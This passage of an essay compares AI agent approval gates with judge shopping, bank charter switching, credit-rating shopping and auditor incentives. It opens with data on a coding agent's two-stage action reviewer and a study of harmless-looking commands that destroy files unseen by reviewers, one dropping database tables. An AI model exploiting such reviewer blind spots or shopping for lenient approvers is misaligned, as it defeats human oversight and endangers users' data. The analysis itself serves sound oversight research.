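The reviewer's instructions also affect the decision. Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages, which use the same model and the same evidence. The first makes a quick decision and is instructed to err towards blocking, and the second reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second stage, the reviewer missed 17% and blocked 0.4%, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms.

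Choosing a different reviewer may not help much if the necessary evidence is missing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports of file damage involved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file, and paired each with a safe version that uses the same command. A reviewer who sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart. When Claude Code's auto mode used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% without review.

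In one case, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, and auto mode allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. Wu and colleagues' own system first runs each command in a sandbox and shows the reviewer what changed. The sandbox run shrank the database from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the system blocked the migration. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part. This system let 7.8% of the 102 tasks end in harm and blocked 1.0% of their safe twins. Without the sandbox evidence, the same reviewer model let 17.6% end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the twins.

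### Judges and conference committees

Anthropic's testers were probably mostly inattentive, but people who study each case carefully can also disagree widely, as US immigration judges do in asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, argues that the most important moment in many of these cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the judge. It compares grant rates across officials and courts, and finds that the chance of asylum varied strongly with the judge's gender and earlier work experience, and with whether the applicant had a lawyer. Between January 2000 and August 2004, judges granted asylum in 54% of cases in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta, according to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*. Part of that gap may reflect differences in the applicants' nationalities.

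Comparing judges within one court removes some of these differences. In the six years to August 2025, one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%, the research group TRAC reported in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In New York, grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. TRAC's 2007 report had found a similarly wide range among New York judges, who denied between 9.5% and 91.6% of cases.

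These gaps overstate the effect of the judge alone. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) lists other influences, including the types of cases a judge hears, whether the applicants are in detention, and current policy. Judges who served in different years also worked under different conditions. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share at the end of that period than at the start. In June 2026, judges denied 94% of asylum cases, so gaps between current judges may be smaller.

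NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a cleaner test in 2014 by splitting its reviewers into two committees and having both review the same randomly chosen 10% or so of submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and the committees disagreed about 43. After adjusting for generally harsh or generous reviewers, they estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

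The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees didn't know that the papers had been duplicated. They disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

A single committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. Both committees accepted the same 99 papers (11.2%), and at least one accepted 302 (34.2%), so requiring one approval instead of two tripled the share of successful papers. The committees agreed more often than chance would predict. If their decisions had been independent, at least one would have accepted 40.3% of the papers. A paper rejected by one committee still had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

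The conference used the more generous rule for these papers, accepting any that either committee recommended unless it had a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for fatal flaws after one committee had recommended them. For most of the other papers the committees disagreed on, nobody can say which committee was right because there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality. The disagreement therefore measures how much the outcome depended on the reviewers, not how many mistakes they made.

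In a separate task, reviewers flagged papers for possible ethical problems, which is the closest parallel to spotting a dangerous request. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. For each of the other 39, an author who could choose the committee could have avoided the flag by picking the one that didn't raise it.

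## Do people and firms choose the lenient reviewer when they can?

Differences between reviewers matter for approver shopping only if requesters act on them. The published data on coding tools can't show whether they do, because the data don't separate choosing a reviewer for leniency from choosing one for convenience. But US banks and plaintiffs in US courts have been able to choose among reviewers for decades, and researchers have studied both. Whether reviewers differ, whether requesters respond to the difference, and whether outcomes get worse as a result are separate questions. For example, a bank might change regulators only to save on fees, and a plaintiff who picks a friendly judge may still deserve to win.

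### How a plaintiff can pick a judge

A plaintiff starts a US federal lawsuit by filing it in one of 94 district courts. The law often allows a choice of court, which makes forum shopping possible. The court then assigns the case to a judge under its own local rules. *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation* (Helmers and Love, 2025) explains that some courts draw from all the judges in the district, but most draw only from judges in the division, or courthouse, where the plaintiff filed. A few divisions have a single judge, so anyone who files there knows who will decide the case. Choosing the judge is called judge shopping, and it works much like typing the project manager's name into an approval form.

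Plaintiffs have less control when they can choose only the court than when they can choose the judge. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, compares choosing the court to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random pool, and judge shopping to a prosecutor placing jurors on the panel.

### Patent cases in Texas

Patent owners could once sue a company almost anywhere it sold its products, and they long favoured the Eastern District of Texas. At its peak in 2015, the district received about two in five new US patent suits. Since the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *TC Heartland*, a patent owner must sue a US company either in its state of incorporation or in a district where it has a regular place of business. By 2018 the Eastern District's share had fallen to about one in seven. But the ruling limited only the choice of court, so a plaintiff could still pick the judge within it.

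In September 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only judge in the Waco division of the Western District of Texas. He told lawyers and the press that he wanted patent cases. In 2021 he received nearly a quarter of all patent cases filed in the US, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Judge Albright continued to lead in patent filings in 2021*. In the first half of 2022 Waco received 501 patent cases, about 25% of the national total, according to *Patent Lawyers* (Curriden, 2022).

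Helmers and Love describe several practices that made Waco attractive to patent owners. Albright scheduled trials for about 18 months after the first case conference, rarely paused a case, and refused most requests to move one elsewhere, even after appeal courts had repeatedly reversed him. The fast schedule also often let patent owners avoid a second reviewer. A company accused of infringement can ask a board at the US patent office to cancel the patent, but the board often declines if the court trial will come before its own deadline.

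To measure how plaintiffs responded, Helmers and Love compared patent suits in the Western District with two groups of suits elsewhere: those the plaintiff could have filed in the Western District and those the plaintiff could not. Albright's arrival should not have affected the ineligible suits, so they served as a baseline. Over 33 months, the number of eligible suits elsewhere fell by 881 relative to that baseline, presumably because plaintiffs had taken them to Waco. Waco gained 460 more suits than other courts lost, and on this estimate nobody would have filed those without the option of choosing Albright. Together, the moved and additional suits made up about 15% of all US patent cases in the period. This is strong evidence that requesters respond to differences between reviewers.

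The 460 extra suits also suggest an effect that the calculations in the previous section left out. Those calculations estimated how likely a dangerous request was to get through once it had been made. If a lenient reviewer is available, requesters may also make requests that they would otherwise have dropped. For example, a developer who would never ask the database owner to approve a large deletion might ask the project manager.

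Whether outcomes got worse is less clear. Of the 460 suits, 321 came from firms that enforce patents without selling products based on them, and Helmers and Love estimate that these suits cost the defendants at least $200 million. Cases before Albright were also more likely to settle without a ruling on whether the patent was valid or infringed, as one would expect if companies were settling weak claims to avoid legal costs. But when a case settles, there is no decision to compare with what another judge would have done. The appeal courts' reversals show that some of Albright's decisions were wrong, but those decisions were about where a case should be heard, not who should win it.

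On 25 July 2022, the Western District's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be randomly assigned among 12 judges. The law firm Goodwin calculated in *The Impact of New Patent Litigation Assignments* (2023) that each judge could then expect about 8% of them. Albright still received about half, according to RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases After Judge Reassignment*. This was mainly because the court kept sending him cases related to ones he already had, especially those with the same patents and parties. Doing so saves another judge from having to study the patent from the beginning, but it also meant that a plaintiff who had chosen Albright before the order could often keep him.

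Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* (2022) reported that plaintiffs filed 308 patent suits in the Western District over the next five months, about 20% fewer than a year earlier, and that the district remained the busiest court for such cases. Many plaintiffs still had a good chance of getting Albright, so the order was only a partial test, and the small drop doesn't show that the choice of judge had mattered little.

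### Lawsuits against government policies

Plaintiffs also use single-judge divisions to block government policies. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) describes state attorneys general and interest groups who challenged federal laws on abortion, gun control and transgender rights in courts where they were sure to get a sympathetic judge.

Judges differ a good deal in such cases. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman 2026) examined challenges to the second Trump administration's immigration policies. In the lower courts, Trump's nominees were twice as likely to side with the government as other Republican presidents' nominees, who were statistically indistinguishable from Democratic presidents' nominees.

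Plaintiffs respond to these differences. Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman studied challenges to immigration policies under Biden and Trump. Their abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), reports that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservatives shopped for individual judges. This may have more to do with opportunity than scruples, since the Brennan Center points out that most single-judge divisions currently lean conservative, which leaves liberal plaintiffs few judges to shop for.

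In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, tried to limit judge shopping. Under its new policy, district courts should randomly assign civil suits across the whole district when the suits seek to block or compel the enforcement of a law or policy across a state or the whole country (Judicial Conference, 2024). Other civil cases could stay with a division's only judge, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*, so the policy did not cover ordinary patent suits.

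The policy was guidance, so district courts could decline to follow it. Three Republican senators wrote to the chief judge of every district court, arguing that federal law lets each court decide how to assign cases and asking them to ignore the policy. One of them, Thom Tillis, had asked the Conference in 2021 to study judge shopping in patent cases and adopt reforms, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial Conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges* (2024). The Northern District of Texas, a popular place to challenge Democratic policies, kept its old rules. In Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines*, the legal commentator Gugliuzza observed that Republican presidents had appointed 10 of that court's 11 active judges.

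There seems to be no national count of the courts that adopted the policy. In September 2026 the Northern District still assigned cases by division, and the Justice Department was increasingly filing its own cases there, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). When the Trump administration loses, it complains about individual judges who block national policies, but it goes to North Texas to get similar rulings in its favour. According to the abstract of the Klermans' study, the limited evidence so far suggests that the 2024 policy has been ineffective, as has *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to block a policy nationwide. Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reported that a Republican senator introduced a bill against judge shopping in July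 2026, but that court observers doubted it would make much difference.

The evidence from policy cases therefore supports the first two claims but can't establish the third, because people disagree about the right outcome of these cases for much the same reasons as the judges do.

### How a bank picks its supervisor

A US commercial bank chooses its supervisor by choosing its charter, the licence under which it operates. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it does not. The supervisors examine the bank and rate its safety from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums,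 delay a merger and lead to orders to change how it does business, so banks have good reason to want a lenient examiner.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared how state and federal examiners rated the same bank, using examinations from 1996 to 2010. Average ratings can't show which supervisors are lenient, because weaker banks may prefer one kind of charter. The study avoided this problem by using a rotation that began in the mid-1990s, in which state and federal examiners take turns with most state-chartered banks rated 1 or 2. They alternate every 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size. Once a bank is in the rotation, whose turn is next doesn't depend on the bank's preferences or financial health.

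Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. If each side did about half of the examinations, federal examiners downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often. The gap was wider among banks that alternated between a state regulator and the Federal Reserve, which made 73% of the downgrades in that group. State examiners made 55% of all upgrades, so they partly undid the federal decisions. Most examinations left the rating unchanged. The average rating worsened by about 0.07 points after a first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 after the following state examination. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because some evidence suggested that banks adjusted their accounts shortly before the federal examiners arrived.

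State examiners seem to have been both lenient and inattentive. They were softest relative to federal examiners when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they understood a bank's problems but wanted to protect local jobs and lending. They were also softer in states that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners, where they may have missed problems. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting jobs in the industry.

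The difference between reviewers is therefore well established. The rotation can't show whether banks seek out lenient reviewers, because the comparison is valid only where banks have no choice. The study found that more banks opened in or moved to states with more lenient examiners, after accounting for the number of banks already there. But those states may have attracted banks for other reasons.

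The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that leniency did harm. States with softer examiners had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to get into severe trouble if federal examiners had previously rated it worse than state examiners had, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap raised the likelihood by 40%. Lenient examiners may have delayed changes that these banks needed. However, nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random, and Agarwal and colleagues add that the best rate of bank trouble is above zero because an economy needs some risk-taking. In their 2013 abstract, they wrote that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" the effectiveness of regulation, but they changed this to "may adversely impact" in the published 2014 version.

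### Banks that change supervisors

Banks that switch charters give more direct evidence of how requesters use a choice of reviewer. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, and about 11% of banks switched at least once. Many switches had ordinary reasons. A third followed mergers, after which banks with different regulators had to settle on one. Managers also said they switched to gain new powers, cut compliance costs or expand nationwide more easily. Chase Manhattan, for instance, changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance. The Richmond Fed quotes another reason for choosing a state charter, that a small bank is more likely to get its phone call answered.

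Rosen excluded banks that switched regulators after a merger and compared the other switching banks' performance before and after the change. Profits generally rose without an increase in the risk of failure. He takes this as evidence that letting banks choose their regulator can be useful and did not set off a "race for the bottom".

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) finds that banks that switched charters were more likely to have their ratings upgraded. Among national banks with a rating of 3, which indicates real concerns, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with about one third of those that stayed. Among state banks with the same rating, half of those that switched got an upgrade, compared with a third of those that stayed. Regulators are supposed to turn away troubled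 applicants, so the banks that switched may already have been recovering. To account for this, Rezende used differences in the fees that regulators charge, which give some banks a reason to switch that doesn't depend on their safety. The improvement in ratings remained large.

Ratings improved whether banks switched from federal to state supervisors or from state to federal, so banks leaving strict federal supervisors for lenient state ones can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps each bank finds the regulator that views its business more favourably. Rezende's results also fit the idea that regulators treat newcomers generously to attract them (see the next section).

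Rezende also found that banks that had switched failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This finding and Rosen's can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. If switching improves a bank's rating without making it safer, the bank may be no more likely to fail than before and still be riskier than others with its new rating. Rosen's data also end before the financial crisis. Rezende offers good evidence that switching can get a bank a better rating than its risk justifies, but neither study shows that the freedom to switch made banking as a whole less safe.

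Colonial Bank may be the clearest case of shopping. In 2008 the OCC was preparing to downgrade it after finding problems in recent examinations. Colonial switched to a state charter that year and failed in 2009. The OCC attributed the switch to its findings, although it had an interest in saying so. The migration example would be similar if the database owner began to raise doubts and the developer moved the request to the on-call engineer before the owner formally refused.

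### The case for letting people choose

Some legal scholars think forum shopping's bad reputation is undeserved. The best-known defence is Friedrich Juenger's, which he made in *Forum Shopping, Domestic and International* (1989) and later in an exchange with Australian lawyers. *The Price of Forum Shopping* (1994), by his critic Opeskin, summarises his argument. Juenger holds that procedures and the rules on which law applies differ too much for anyone to expect the same result in every court. He also thinks uniformity isn't worth having for its own sake, because a choice of courts lets injured people escape bad laws that would unreasonably deny them compensation. He says a lawyer who failed to advise a client about the most favourable court might even breach professional ethics, and that defendants can try to halt a case or start proceedings elsewhere.

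In *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, Bookman adds that choosing among countries' courts can protect access to justice, help private parties enforce regulations and encourage legal reform. Helmers and Love also accept that forum shopping can help, because a court that attracts many cases of one kind may become good at handling them.

Opeskin replies by appealing to the rule of law. People can plan their lives only if they can find out in advance what the law requires, and they can't do that if the legal consequences of an act depend on where someone later chooses to sue. His main example is an Australian case about a car accident in the Northern Territory. The main parties lived in the Territory, but the plaintiff sued in Victoria, where the law on damages was less restrictive. The High Court applied the Territory's law, which removed the advantage of suing elsewhere. Opeskin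 agrees with Juenger that uniform results are unlikely in international cases. But he argues that they are achievable within Australia, where courts share most of their rules, and that even partial predictability is better than none.

This reply fits approval gates well, because a company can usually give all its reviewers the same rules. If the company forbids deleting rows that another system needs, the answer shouldn't depend on whom the developer asks. But Juenger's point about the defendant is hard to apply to approval gates. In court, the defendant has a reason to object to the plaintiff's choice, although Helmers and Love note that a defendant who wants a transfer must show that another court is "clearly more convenient". When a developer sends the migration to the project manager, the people who depend on the billing system may not even know about the request.

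The defence is stronger where the usual reviewer is bad at the job. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found evidence that switching lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and do as little work as possible. A database owner might likewise refuse every migration because refusing takes less effort than reading the script. The developer would then have a fair reason to want someone else to decide, but that person should still know the database.

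## Do reviewers become more lenient when they compete to be chosen?

The OCC and the state banking departments get most of their income from fees that banks pay, so a supervisor loses money when a bank switches away. That gives supervisors a reason to please banks, which may help explain why Rezende found better ratings after switches in both directions. If so, the freedom to switch also changed how supervisors judged banks. Reviewers at an approval gate could similarly relax their standards in order to be chosen, and a company would then gain little by removing only the most lenient one.

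Verdicts can become too favourable even when no reviewer relaxes anything, and this simpler case comes first.

### The best of several honest ratings

Before a company sells a bond, it usually pays a credit rating agency to publish an opinion on how likely the company is to repay. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model a market in which the company can look at several agencies' ratings and publish only the most favourable. The agencies are honest, and their errors average out to zero. The published ratings are still too high on average, because the ratings the company picks tend to be those that err upward.

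The size of this bias is easy to work out for two agencies. Suppose that each rating equals the bond's true quality plus an error, and that the errors *X* and *Y* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(*X*, *Y*) = (*X* + *Y*)/2 + |*X* − *Y*|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference *X* − *Y* has standard deviation √2*σ*, and its absolute value averages 2*σ*/√π. The published rating is therefore too high by *σ*/√π on average, or about 0.56*σ*. Adding honest agencies makes the published rating less accurate, because the average error rises to 0.85*σ* with three agencies and 1.54*σ* with ten.

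The bias is proportional to *σ*, so issuers gain most from shopping when agencies disagree a lot. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that agencies disagree a lot about complex assets, and that the growing complexity of securities before the 2008 financial crisis could have inflated ratings without any agency becoming dishonest. Shared mistakes reduce the bias. If the errors have correlation *ρ*, the figures above are multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between language models. With that correlation, picking the better of two ratings adds 0.44 standard deviations instead of 0.56.

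A developer with a risky migration needs approval rather than a high score, but the selection works the same way. As in the earlier example of ten careful reviewers, a developer who asks enough of them will probably get an approval even if none of them is lenient.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors take the published rating at face value. Investors who knew that the issuer had picked the best of three could subtract 0.85 standard deviations and be right on average. Skreta and Veldkamp find that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but warn that it could cause the market for ratings to collapse.

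Selection doesn't seem to fully explain higher ratings in real bond markets. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that corporate bond ratings from the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, rose as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Those two rated nearly all US corporate bonds anyway, so issuers had little opportunity to hide the worse rating, and the agencies themselves had probably become more generous.

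### Judges who want more cases

Unlike rating agencies, which earn a fee for each rating, US federal judges earn the same salary however many cases are filed in their court. Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that a few judges still want more cases, and that those few are enough to cause trouble. They call a court's efforts to attract cases "forum selling". Their main example is the Eastern District of Texas, which was patent owners' favourite court before Waco.

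Judges in the Eastern District of Texas were fairly open about wanting patent cases. T. John Ward, who built up the district's patent work, said that "when I came to the bench, I sought out patent cases". Leonard Davis, a former chief judge, said he had wanted interesting cases. Klerman and Reilly suggest two other possible motives, the prestige of running the country's leading patent court and the benefit to a rural economy. Texas had recently limited injury lawsuits, and patent suits gave local lawyers new work. One hotel manager reported that a major patent trial had brought in 90% of a month's business. The judges may not have favoured patent owners consciously, since motives like these can affect which answer seems right. In a more recent study of why judges compete for patent cases, Gugliuzza and Anderson (2025) also consider intellectual interest and earlier experience.

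Since the plaintiff alone picks the court, a judge who wants more cases has to please plaintiffs. One way is to refuse summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. Patent owners win over 60% of trials but only 29% of summary judgments. Between 2000 and mid-2015, summary judgment ended 0.8% of the patent cases that the Eastern District resolved, compared with 3.7% in all other districts. The share was lower partly because judges there denied more requests. When an accused company asked for summary judgment that a patent was invalid, it succeeded 18% of the time in the Eastern District and 31% of the time nationwide.

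These comparisons aren't conclusive, because patent owners chose which cases to file there and may have chosen unusual ones. The judges might also have granted few summary judgments because they liked jury trials. But they made parties in patent cases, and not in other cases, send a letter asking for permission before requesting summary judgment. This rule is better evidence of forum selling than the low rate of summary judgments, because a general preference for juries doesn't explain it.

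The district's share of new patent suits rose from 9% in 2009 to 44% in the first half of 2015. Part of the rise only reflects a change in how suits had to be filed. Until September 2011, a patent owner could sue many unrelated companies in one lawsuit, which was especially common in East Texas. Congress then required separate suits. In 2010 the district had 10% of the cases but 25% of the defendants. Its share kept growing after the change, even as the court got slower, and Klerman and Reilly conclude that speed was not the only reason plaintiffs chose the district.

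Most federal judges made no effort to attract patent cases. That hardly mattered, because the law then let patent owners sue almost anywhere, and Eastern District judges who didn't want these cases could leave them to colleagues who did. Similarly, most of a company's reviewers could be strict with little effect if developers can always find the two or three who like being asked.

Forum selling may also pressure courts that would rather not take part. By the end of 1996, the bankruptcy court in Delaware had 87% of the country's large corporate bankruptcies. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whose work Klerman and Reilly summarise, argues that the court attracted these cases by approving high professional fees and whatever plan the company's managers proposed. Courts elsewhere then copied these practices to get cases back. Of the firms that reorganised in Delaware between 1991 and 1996, 54%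 failed within five years, compared with 31% in New York and 14% in other courts. LoPucki's critics reply that firms at greater risk of failing may have preferred Delaware because it was cheap and fast. Creditors also have some say in where a company files, which limits how far a court can go to please managers.

Companies that arbitrate disputes over web addresses have a clearer financial motive to be lenient. Since 1999, a trademark owner who objects to someone else's address has been able to take the dispute to one of these private companies. The trademark owner picks the company and pays it, and the company usually picks the arbitrator. Early studies found that trademark owners won more often with the two companies that came to dominate the market, while a third, with a lower win rate, closed in less than two years. One of the dominant companies issued eleven press releases in mid-2001,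 ten of them about victories for trademark owners. The companies had similar lists of arbitrators, but the dominant companies gave more cases to arbitrators who had sided with trademark owners. A company could therefore become more lenient by changing which arbitrators it assigned, even if each arbitrator kept ruling the same way.

A later statistical analysis by Kesan and Gallo found that efficiency, not bias, explained which companies succeeded. Klerman and Reilly call the analysis impressive but have trouble reconciling it with the earlier numbers, and they would like someone to do so.

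They don't think competition between courts is always harmful. When two companies sign a contract, they often agree on a court for any future dispute. Neither knows yet which of them will sue, so both have a reason to want a fair and competent court. New York attracted many such contracts by setting up a commercial division with expert judges. Competition becomes harmful when one side chooses alone, as a developer does when picking a reviewer for the migration without asking the billing team.

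### Car inspections in New York

The best measurements of how competition changes reviewers come from car emissions tests. In New York State, private garages run these tests at prices the state sets, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can attract them by passing more cars. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year, and may also go to another garage for repairs, which are worth far more than the test.

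In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, this is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

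Rival garages were not located at random, so areas with many of them might differ in other ways. Garages close together might, for example, learn tricks from one another. The study addressed this by checking cases where garages had less reason to compete. Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbouring garages at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so can't lose customers, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

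Competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier but had almost no effect on newer ones. The test equipment reads fault data from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase the faults shortly before the test. Erasing them also resets several indicators, which read "ready" again only after some driving. The rules allowed two unready indicators on the older cars but only one on the newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all these patterns.

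New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and couldn't offer an introductory price, so a reputation for passing cars may have been one of the few things they could compete on.

Each rival's effect is still small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of older tailpipe tests, estimated that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A garage has reasons to please its customers even if the nearest rival is miles away. Removing a few competitors would therefore not make inspectors strict, although the first rival seems to matter about three times as much as the average one.

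### What a reviewer of AI requests gains

An employee who reviews an agent's requests usually has no such incentive. A database owner who becomes known for quick approvals just gets more scripts to read, and one who wants to be left alone might refuse more often to discourage people from asking. Some reviewers may enjoy being useful, or have a manager who counts how many requests they clear, but the pressure to be lenient is probably weaker than at a garage.

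The pressure to be lenient could be stronger for companies that sell AI reviewers, because a user who finds the reviewer too strict can turn it off or switch products. Anthropic's second review stage, for example, blocks far fewer ordinary actions than the first stage alone but misses more dangerous ones. That may well have been the right decision, since a reviewer that users turn off catches nothing, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic lowered its standards to win customers. But customers notice every false alarm and may never find out about a miss, so competition for users mainly encourages companies to reduce false alarms. Employers, who are harmed when a database is deleted, may push the other way.

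### When a requester prefers a strict reviewer

Requesters don't always want the most lenient reviewer. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study people who need a certificate to persuade somebody else, like a company that wants an industry body to endorse its technology so that users will adopt it. The company chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they sympathise with it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement persuades more users.

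The same trade-off applies to the migration. Suppose half of all scripts are safe, and an operations team decides whether to run a script after a reviewer approves it. A lenient reviewer approves every safe script and half of the dangerous ones, while a strict reviewer approves 90% of the safe scripts and 10% of the dangerous ones. The lenient reviewer approves 75% of all scripts, but only two thirds of those are safe. The strict reviewer approves 50%, of which 90% are safe.

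If the team runs only scripts that are at least 80% likely to be safe, the lenient reviewer's approval won't persuade it, so the developer will choose the strict reviewer. If the team accepts 60%, the developer will choose the lenient one. Gill and Sgroi (2011) summarise the general result in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*: the requester prefers the most lenient reviewer whose approval the audience will still follow.

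Requesters with better proposals can therefore use more lenient reviewers. If 80% of a developer's scripts are safe, a script approved by the lenient reviewer is 89% likely to be safe, which is enough for the team. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this idea in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, which studies the industry bodies that endorse technical standards, and found that better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. So a developer who picks a lenient reviewer doesn't necessarily have a bad script.

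Gill and Sgroi find that a company that can change its product's price after seeing the verdict always picks either the toughest or the softest reviewer available. The toughest is best when buyers start out sceptical and know little about the product themselves, because a pass then greatly raises the price they will pay.

All of this depends on an audience that knows who gave the approval and how strict that reviewer is, and then makes a decision that matters to the requester. If an approval gate records only "approved", the operations team doesn't know who gave the approval and can't tell a strict approval from a lenient one, so the developer has no reason to seek out the strict reviewer. A team that understood this would treat every approval as lenient and, if it wanted 80% safety, would run nothing, even from careful developers.

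Adding the reviewer's name to the record would meet the first condition but not the second. The team would also need to know the reviewer's catch rate, and the approval rate is a poor guide to that. Knowing about earlier refusals would also help. *Fear of Rejection, Tiered Certification, and Transparency* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole) treats the publicity that applications receive and the coarseness of ratings as separate features of a certification market. A record that contains only "approved" gives the coarsest possible rating and omits failed attempts.

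The third condition is the hardest to meet. Most gates have no operations team, and the approval itself starts the action, as in *Agent-First Tool API*. The software treats all valid approvals alike, so no one is there to give a strict reviewer's approval more weight. The closest substitute is whoever investigates after an accident. A developer who expects someone to ask why the project manager approved a database deletion may prefer the database owner as reviewer. That incentive is probably weak, because most actions are never investigated.

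### The Gujarat audit experiment

If competition makes reviewers lenient, ending it should make them stricter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

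The experiment covered 473 plants. A random draw left 240 under the ordinary system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians measured some of the same emissions again soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the technicians' measurements.

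Under the ordinary system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level was. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Emissions from the plants they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

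Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So at least part of the improvement came from auditors changing their behaviour when the incentives changed, rather than from plants being sent to more honest auditors. This is stronger evidence than the patent courts or the car inspections can give, because plants were assigned to the new system at random.

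The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and the possibility of a second measurement together. Random assignment meant that a false report no longer brought an auditor repeat business, and central payment stopped plants from withholding the fee. But the possibility of a second measurement might have deterred false reports even if plants had still chosen their auditors. The fixed fee was also set to cover the cost of proper measurements, which the lower fees for many ordinary audits apparently didn't cover, so some auditors may have improved because they could afford to do the work.

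Accuracy pay started a year later, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system and knew that the technicians did turn up. To separate the effects of all four changes, researchers would need up to 16 groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes, and 473 plants would have been too few to compare that many groups precisely.

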